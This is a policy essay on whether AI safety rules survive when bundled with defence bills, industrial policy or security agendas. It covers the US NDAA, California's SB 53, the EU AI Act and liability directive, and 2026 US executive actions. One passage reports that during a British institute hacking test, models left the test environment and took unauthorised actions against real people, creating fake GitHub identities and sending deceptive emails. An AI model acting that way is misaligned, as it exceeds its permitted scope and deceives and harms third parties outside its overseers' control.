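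It's hard to imagine Congress finding floor time for a separate bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI, or to make intelligence agencies record whether their AI systems are fair. The argument from scarce time is convincing for rules this small. But neither Kraus nor the Congressional Research Service describes anyone giving something up to get them. The defence bill's supporters gave up very little by accepting them, and an army that relies on AI has its own reasons to want AI that works. These sections are therefore weak evidence that a package can carry a rule that powerful people oppose.

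### What the defence bill has left behind

At the end of 2024, two government AI bodies existed only by executive action. One was the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI from attack. The other was the AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. House and Senate committees had approved bills to write the government's AI testing work into law, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Congress to act before the year ended.

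Congressional leaders discussed adding a package of AI bills to the year's final legislation but failed to agree on one. The fiscal 2025 defence act gave the security centre a basis in law but left the institute without one. A better explanation for the difference than cost is that Republicans could wait. They had just won the presidency and both chambers, and many of them disliked the Biden administration's AI policy. If the talks failed, they could write their own policy a few weeks later. Cost can't explain the difference, because the institute's tests were voluntary and the biggest developers supported them.

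Riders can also be blocked from must-pass bills. The leaders of the committee that would normally handle a rider can object to it, and the White House can press negotiators to take it out. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove the GAIN AI Act from a defence bill, and negotiators left it out. The act would have given American buyers of advanced chips priority over Chinese ones. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the same bill also failed.

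Chip controls are doing better in the bill for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers added the AI Overwatch Act in July, and that Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. Tiahrt (2026) opposed attaching the controls in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, arguing that they would harm the American chip industry.

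On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put three bills in the package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
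- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips that they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and would give allied countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill but were expected to do so within days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He also expected Congress to make concessions to Trump in return.

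Negotiators have already weakened one of the measures. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version lets them do so with American permission. The change is a concession to ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

Congress had a must-pass bill in both years, so having one can't explain why chip controls failed in 2025 but nearly passed in 2026. Scott endorsed the controls shortly before opening a televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators from both parties asking about chips smuggled into China. The defence bill gave lawmakers somewhere to put the controls when support for them grew, but it didn't create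 that support.

Senators also tried to use the fiscal 2027 bill to help AI companies work together on safety. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep that law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. In July 2026 Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for AI labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Critics suspect the companies of having other motives, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

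Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The exemption may not be in the final package. If negotiators leave it out, it will be another measure, like the AI Safety Institute, that was left out of the defence bill despite support from large AI companies.

### Whom the defence provisions reach

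The main objection to this view is that the rules in defence acts mostly bind the government and its suppliers. Suppliers only have to meet standards meant to reduce risks to the Pentagon, which are not always the same as risks to the public. For example, a model could be well protected against theft and still give a teenager dangerous advice.

The Pentagon may also weaken the rules in practice. Its AI Acceleration Strategy says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend). The strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth says will target "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities". A long safety assessment could easily count as a barrier. Kraus warns that the assessment framework might focus less on safety than the wording of section 1533 suggests.

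Supporters of the defence route can reply that the government is a large customer, and that the companies selling to it also sell to other customers. The Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, offers systems from companies such as Google and xAI. If a developer secures its offices, computers and staff access to win a defence contract, the same measures may protect the models it sells to the public. This argument is stronger for security than for testing, because a developer can test a special military version thoroughly without doing the same for the public version.

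The Pentagon also has its own reasons to carry out the security sections. Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes secure use, so sections 1512 and 1513 are probably in less danger than the ethical requirements in section 1533. If the department finishes the contract standards on time but weakens the ethics tests, the objection will have been correct about the broader safety rules but not about security.

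The yearly defence bill gives Congress a way to respond. Hegseth can change a strategy at any time, but section 1533 remains law until Congress repeals it or it expires, and legislators can add to it the following year. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would put the Pentagon's process for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. It would also order security standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A section on another subject adds accountability measures for purchasing reforms Congress passed the year before, so legislators do sometimes check whether the Pentagon has done what they asked.

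Legislators may need to press the Pentagon on AI safety more than once. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. An annual bill gives legislators regular chances to press the department, but they have to keep caring about AI safety for several years. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill also orders a system for using AI agents across the department "at scale and speed", so the committee is asking for both faster adoption and more safeguards.

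Congress can use a defence act to bind private companies, including AI developers. The fiscal 2026 act includes the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI, chips and supercomputing, and authorises $150 million a year for two years to carry out the restrictions. The chip bills in the fiscal 2027 package would also bind private companies. But Congress has been much more willing to use defence acts to limit what American companies may sell to or fund in China than to require safety tests at home.

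### California's computing cluster

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The same law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups access to the kind of computing power that large AI companies have.

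SB 53 looks like a classic package, with duties for large companies and a benefit, the CalCompute cluster, for smaller ones. But an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, also included the cluster, so it can't explain why only SB 53 became law. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

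SB 53's lighter duties explain much more of why it became law than its public cluster does. The bill leaves out SB 1047's annual outside audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophic harm. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of that advice. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed the new bill. The lighter duties mattered far more to frontier developers than the cluster, which they didn't need.

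The computing cluster in SB 1047 probably didn't win the bill many votes in the legislature. The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so there were few votes left to win. The obstacle was the governor, who objected in his veto message to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, and including a cluster couldn't resolve that objection.

CalCompute may have helped in other ways. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for public computing, sponsored both bills alongside AI safety organisations. SB 53 also began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and it had already passed the state Senate when Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025. The Senate still had to approve the changes, but Wiener didn't need a new bill. This is the closest California comes to the defence bill's advantage, though it came from the whistleblower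 rules as well as CalCompute.

The timing of SB 53 also favored safety. Its duties on developers began in January 2026 and didn't have to wait for CalCompute, the other half of the package. Work on CalCompute depends on the legislature providing money.

New York funded a public computing cluster, Empire AI, through its 2024 budget and separately passed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. A state can evidently pass this kind of law without offering computing power in return, so including CalCompute in SB 53 probably gained the bill a committed sponsor and an early start, but few votes.

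## The view that industrial goals crowd out safety rules

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only after Scott Wiener had left out most of what frontier developers disliked about the earlier bill. Critics of bundling think safety advocates usually have to make concessions like these, and bigger ones when safety rules are in the same package as plans for industrial growth. Much of their evidence comes from the European Union, whose leaders want both to regulate AI and to build companies that can compete with American ones.

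### Why growth might win

The benefits of safety rules are spread thinly, which is a bigger disadvantage when the rules compete with industrial goals that bring quick and visible gains. When a government loosens a rule for an AI start-up, the company notices at once, and so does the minister who wants a national champion. The benefit of a safety rule is also uncertain, because nobody can say how many accidents a testing duty will prevent, even though a company can estimate what the duty will cost it.

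Once both goals are in one package, negotiators start to treat each safety duty as a limit on growth and ask how much of it they can accept. They then drop the most expensive duties first, even if those would prevent the most harm. Supporters of regulation also have to argue in terms of growth. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of it, called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

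Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels, has made this case in the most detail. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Two other watchdogs, the French Observatoire des Multinationales and the German LobbyControl, reached similar conclusions about their own governments.

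Meeting counts are weak evidence of influence, since companies that must comply with a law have more reason to ask officials about it. The watchdogs' account of two European start-ups is better evidence. Mistral AI of France had 22 employees, and its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company started. Aleph Alpha of Germany had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the government took up this argument.

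Some scholars argue that safety rules need not slow growth. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to medicines and aviation, where strict rules have often helped innovation; people fly because they trust aircraft. If AI is similar, negotiators who treat every duty as a burden on industry are mistaken, and their mistake will also hurt the industry they want to help.

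### The case for trimming

The other side has a serious argument, and its best-known advocate is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The European Commission asked him for a report on why Europe was falling behind economically, which it describes on its page *The future of European competitiveness*. The report, published in September 2024, warned that excessive regulation makes it harder to do business and criticised unclear overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Draghi also argued that only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, could afford to comply, and that young firms might choose not to operate in Europe.

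Timing strengthens this argument. The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal with narrow AI systems in mind, such as software that classifies images, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating it. Rules written for one generation of technology can be a poor fit for the next. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that small models trained on better data could already outperform larger ones in 2023, so a rule based on computing power will become less accurate over time. On this view, removing a poorly targeted duty corrects an error without reducing public protection.

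*Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and argues that if a rule is too onerous for small businesses, lawmakers should drop it for large ones too. That doesn't follow, because an audit that would ruin a company of 20 people may be a negligible expense for a company of 20,000, whose product probably reaches far more people. The burden on small firms is a much better reason to exempt them than to repeal the rule.

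The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* takes a middle position, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. It found significant practical hurdles to complying with the AI Act and looked for ways to remove them without weakening the law's protections. The two sides could therefore agree on some cuts, but they disagree about whether legislators under pressure to help industry would go on to weaken protections too.

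### The fight over foundation models

Foundation models are AI models that developers train on broad data and other companies can adapt to many uses. The 2021 proposal put hardly any duties on their developers. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a draft that required developers to look for and reduce the harm their models might do to people's safety and rights, the environment and democracy. Developers also had to involve independent experts in this work.

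By the autumn, Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models, including outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. France, Germany and Italy refused, and the talks deadlocked on 10 November, as scholars recounted on Verfassungsblog (2023).

The three governments put their alternative in a short informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, where it fails and how the developer tested it. Nobody would face sanctions at first, but governments could create them later, after studying the problem, if developers kept breaking the transparency rules. Volker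 Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defended the plan as necessary for a place in the "top AI league worldwide", according to The Decoder.

Industry groups made similar demands. CCIA Europe and 14 other trade associations asked negotiators to regulate high-risk uses rather than the underlying technology. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".

Spain circulated a compromise on 28 November, recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It sorted models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train them. The table traces each duty from the three governments' paper to the 2024 law. The law's text is taken from the European Commission's pages for *Article 51*, *Article 53* and *Article 101*, and from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

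| Matter | Three governments | Spanish draft | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier | Opposed | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10,000 business users | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision |
| Information about the model | Model cards | Technical documentation, all models | The same, with an exemption for open-source models outside the stricter tier |
| Evaluation | Test results as possible content of a model card | All models | Stricter tier only, including adversarial tests |
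| Reducing systemic risks | Codes of conduct | Stricter tier | Stricter tier |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the Commission | Report to the AI Office |
| Cybersecurity | Some level of security, described in the model card | Stricter tier | Stricter tier |
| Copyright and training data | No duty | Copyright policy and public summary, all models | The same |
| Role of codes | In place of binding duties | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance until a European standard exists |
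| Penalties | None at first | Enforcement by a new AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments lost on nearly every point. Their codes remained, but only as a way for developers to show compliance with binding duties. Agence Europe concluded at the time that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the same deal a major victory for Big Tech because it compares the law with Parliament's June draft. Most foundation models ended up with only transparency and copyright duties. The final text also dropped the independent experts and lets developers evaluate their own models. Microsoft had asked for the experts' removal, and the US government had suggested that they need only be "sufficiently" independent. Losing the independent experts was probably the most important loss, because an outside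 expert can find problems that a company would prefer not to find, and it fits the crowding-out view well.

In the last ten days, negotiators dropped the evaluation duty for ordinary models, but they also put more models in the stricter tier by lowering its compute threshold tenfold, to ten trillion trillion operations. Even so, Corporate Europe Observatory could name only one model that met the new threshold in early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4.

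### Why the binding duties survived

The governments of three of the EU's largest economies, backed by much of the industry, asked for a system without sanctions, but the EU adopted one with fines. This is the hardest case to explain if industrial goals crowd out safety rules.

Parliament's veto was probably the main reason the model duties survived. The three governments wanted an AI Act, and their own paper welcomed it, but the Council couldn't pass the law alone. Opponents of the model duties therefore needed Parliament's agreement to get the rest of the Act. A failed deal would have been bad for both sides. If the December talks had collapsed, the law would have slipped to 2024 and perhaps past the June elections, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023).

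The size of the package may also have helped the model rules survive. Negotiators settled them in a first session of 22 hours. In the second, they turned to policing and national security, where Agence Europe thought the Council had the upper hand. The Council won exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition. Nobody has published evidence that one side traded concessions on models for concessions on policing, but the sequence is consistent with a trade. If there was one, bundling protected the model rules but weakened a different safeguard.

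Defenders of the crowding-out view can also argue that the duties survived because they cost European companies so little. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and only an American model met the threshold. This explanation is plausible, but it narrows their claim from industrial policy removing safety rules to industrial policy protecting domestic companies from costs. It also doesn't account for reports, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that France and Germany were still seeking changes after the December deal. They had little reason to if the duties were harmless to their companies, but a start-up that hopes to catch up with OpenAI must expect to cross the threshold eventually.

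After the law passed, companies shifted their lobbying to the code of practice, which spells out what the law's duties require. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The group argues that large companies succeeded in weakening the code. If so, the duties became somewhat weaker even though the law did not change.

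These rules have still lasted longer than the crowding-out view would suggest. The stricter tier's duties began in August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not change the 10^25 threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Euronews (2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*) calls this the first test of enforcement. Both companies are American, so these cases can't show whether the Commission would be as firm with a European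 developer.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a companion directive to the AI Act to help people who sue over harm from AI. Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. She suspects discrimination but can't see how the software works. Under the directive, if she could show that her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to hand over technical documents. If she then proved fault and harm, the court would presume that the fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

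Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's weaknesses. The test of plausibility was vague. For AI outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if proving the cause was excessively difficult. If the software had only recommended rejecting the applicant and a manager had made the decision, the directive might not have covered her.

Legislators set the proposal aside until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission sent them an updated version in July 2024. Draghi's report followed in September. In January 2025 the Commission turned Draghi's ideas into a work plan, the Competitiveness Compass, and promised companies simpler rules and less reporting.

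Parliament at first kept working on the AI Liability Directive. Axel Voss, the member in charge of it, published a timetable on 21 January 2025 that ended with adoption in February 2026, and a public consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal (Inside Global Tech, *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025). It formally withdrew the directive in October.

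The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and that it would consider whether to make another proposal. Critics saw a different reason, and Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* ties the decision to a wider shift towards deregulation. At a summit in Paris that week, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape" and US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler regulation. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that opponents called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while some in industry hoped it would simplify a patchwork of rules.

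The Commission's reason is partly true. Members of Parliament had disagreed about the directive in December 2024, and Frattone thinks its prospects were poor even before the Paris summit. But nobody had really tested whether an agreement was possible. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, its chair at the time, was willing to continue, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, but only three months after the Commission's announcement.

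The Commission also dropped its proposed ePrivacy Regulation in the same work programme. Critics can count this as more deregulation, but that proposal dated from 2017, so the Commission can equally say that it too had no prospect of agreement. The long delay also shows that the Commission will leave a stalled proposal pending for years when it wants to. Most likely, real disagreement made the liability directive easy to drop, and the competitiveness drive determined the timing.

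In Frattone's view, the withdrawal affects people harmed by AI more than it affects companies. The EU had already revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, but that law compensates only for injury, damage to property and lost data. The rejected job applicant has suffered none of these, so she must rely on whatever her own country's law offers.

This case supports the idea that industrial goals can push out safety rules, but it is much weaker evidence that bundling them with other policies does so, because the liability directive was a separate proposal. By 2025 the AI Act and the new product liability law had both passed, so nobody had to accept the directive to get either of them. The duties on AI models had faced stronger opposition in 2023, but they survived as part of a package that everybody wanted to pass.

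### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies don't oppose every safety rule, and the economist Bruce Yandle tried to explain why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers support the same laws because they take customers from the closed bars.

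A rule that both groups support is hard to repeal. Yandle thought reformers would do best to cut paperwork, which saves companies and regulators time without upsetting the bargain behind the rule.

If the theory applies to AI, large developers will defend duties that they already meet and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, such as written safety procedures, standard model evaluations and strong cybersecurity. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that leading companies may lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power to keep newcomers out. Under the theory, large developers would also favour duties that fall on their customers, but they would fight liability, outside inspection and disclosure of training data, which give power or information to people they don't control.

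The lobbying of 2023 fits the second half of the prediction well. Google and Microsoft wanted the companies that use their models to be responsible for compliance, and both opposed disclosing copyrighted training data. The lobbying fits the first half less well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for more AI regulation in the United States, but he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, a threat he later withdrew. A compute threshold exempts small companies, so it does little to protect large ones from new competitors. The model duties seem to have passed with many supporters who wanted them on principle and very few who stood to profit from them.

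That may change now that the largest developers have paid for the staff and tests they need to comply. If Yandle is right, they will start opposing repeal of the evaluation duty and ask the EU to extend it to smaller developers and to open models below the threshold, but they will still resist independent experts.

### Evidence that would count against the view

The crowding-out view would be hard to defend if a competitiveness package left a costly duty on European companies in place, with the same scope and start date. The model duties don't quite meet this test, because at first they fell mainly on American developers. A better test will come when the AI Office has to decide whether to fine a European developer whose model is above the threshold, or keep that model off the market, while the EU is still trying to build leading AI companies of its own.

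If safety duties shrink just as much in stand-alone bills with no industrial goals, the cause is the lobbying power of AI companies rather than bundling. The liability directive was a separate proposal and still failed, which supports the lobbying explanation, but one case isn't enough to confirm it.

Evidence of what happens after a cut would also help. If the EU trims a duty and companies keep testing their systems as thoroughly as before, with no rise in serious incidents, the competitiveness side would have a good claim that the cut removed a burden and little else. For the liability directive, researchers could check court records to see whether people harmed by AI win compensation under national law about as often as people harmed by other products.

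## The view that a security agenda keeps only the safety rules it needs

The third view of bundling is that when governments link AI safety to national security, they keep only the safety rules that security officials need. An intelligence agency, for example, wants to know whether an AI model can break into a power company's computers, but it has little use for a law like the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped a rejected job applicant challenge hiring software.

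On this view, linking AI safety to a security agenda affects which safety rules survive, rather than strengthening or weakening safety as a whole. The rules that should survive are those against using AI for cyberattacks, help with making weapons, the theft of models, and access by foreign rivals. Rules on discrimination, harm to consumers and disclosure to the public should tend to fall away, even when they cost companies little. On the crowding-out view, the expensive rules should go first, whatever they protect people from.

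Safety rules that don't serve a security agenda could be lost in two ways. Security officials may push for the rules they need and ignore the rest. Presidents also have unusually broad legal powers over national security, so a president who can't get a bill through Congress will find it easier to impose a security rule on companies than a rule about discrimination.

### The reporting duty of October 2023

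President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered far more than security. It directed agencies to write guidance on discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and public benefits, to protect patients and consumers, and to work out how to label AI-generated content. Those parts mostly assigned tasks to officials, while the part that bound AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents collect information from companies for national defence.

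The reporting duty applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU later chose. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. They had to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or exploit flaws in software. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. All this information went to the government, and none of it had to be published.

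The order therefore fits the view well. Biden could use the Defense Production Act to demand security information, but he had no comparable power to make developers report on discrimination.

Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which fits the view badly. The reporting duty dealt with cyberattacks, biological weapons and model theft, so a security agenda should have kept it, yet it ended on the same day as the guidance on discrimination. It had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had never finished a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. But Trump's party had promised to repeal the order as a whole, and nobody seems to have reviewed its parts individually first, so a fairer test of the view is which parts his administration later brought back.

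### What the renamed institutes kept

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The table compares what each government wanted its institute to work on before and after the change.

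| Subject | Britain, before | Britain, after | United States, before | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimes such as fraud and child abuse images | No separate team | New team with the Home Office | Guidance on AI-generated images | Not named |
| AI escaping human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of Biden's order | Not named |
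| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped | Yes, in work with research partners | Dropped |
| Labels for AI-generated content | Not a main task | Not a main task | Yes | Not named |
| AI from rival countries | Not named | Not named | Not named | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Role abroad | Share findings with allies | The same | Lead a network of institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign rules |

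Both governments kept work on cyberattack and weapons risks and dropped work on bias, as the view predicts. The British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute removed AI fairness from its instructions to research partners in March 2025, three months before it was renamed.

The British institute also kept studying how AI might escape human control, which is not one of the four subjects this view predicts will survive. Dropping its work on bias may have changed little. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that the institute had focused on security from the start, and British equality law still applies to an employer whose software discriminates, whatever the institute tests.

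Security testing can also uncover problems that nobody was looking for. In July 2026, the British institute's test of two models' hacking skills produced evidence about deception and control. During the test, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

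Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release for cyber risks, misuse and threats to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

### American executive action in 2026

From June to December 2026, the Trump administration acted on frontier models at least five times without a new law. One reason was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities.

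| Action | Legal basis | Does it bind developers? | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on model reviews, 2 June | The president's general authority; the order names no statute | No | Cyber capabilities, using classified benchmarks | Biological weapons, discrimination, consumer harm, published results |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5, 12 June | Export control powers | Yes | Nothing; it was a response to one vulnerability | Standards for other models; a hearing for the company |
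| Accord with six companies, 29 September | A signed pledge | No, although Trump calls it "morally binding" | Whether companies' own controls work | Penalties; discrimination is not among the risks it names |
| Demand for incident reports, 9 October | None stated beyond a "national security obligation" | Officials say so | Nothing in advance | Any stated penalty |
| Deadlines for the accord, 3 December | The same pledge | No | Whether companies hire auditors and set standards | A date for finishing the audits |

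### The 30-day review

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, first decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the early access is meant to help the partners strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing.

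Industry had already won a shorter review. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The Next Web describes the draft's testing as mandatory, but BGR mentions only the longer access period. Trump abandoned the draft and then signed a weaker version without the usual ceremony.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) points out that even the weaker version was a large change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but argues that it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, officials had used the reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.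 The voluntary rule reached the leading developers within four months, so it has survived in practice better than many binding rules.

However, the order restores only part of what Biden's reporting duty covered. It brings back cyber testing, but only as a request. It doesn't mention biological weapons, even though a security agenda should keep testing for those risks, and it doesn't restore the reports on computing clusters.

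The administration showed the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Nolan also cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access. That could close a gap in many earlier proposals, which did not address companies' own use of unreleased models.

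Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. That would be odd if security needs alone decided the framework's scope, because US officials worry a great deal about open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Officials can test those models without permission once they are public, but that is too late for a pre-release review.

### The ban on foreign access to Fable 5

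Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department in effect required permission for one model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its public chatbot, so in practice, Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

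The ban protected Americans and foreigners from whatever was wrong with Fable 5, but only as a side effect of a rule about foreign access. It set no standard that Anthropic could meet to get the model back on the market, and it gave other developers no way to tell when their own models might be banned. Bullock leaves open whether the vulnerability that prompted the ban was serious enough to justify it. He objects that the government was caught by surprise and fell back on "potentially legally questionable" powers that Congress had not designed for AI, without giving Anthropic due process.

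### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies on 29 September: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered agencies to adopt the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls in the two-page text:

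1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. The risks to watch include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

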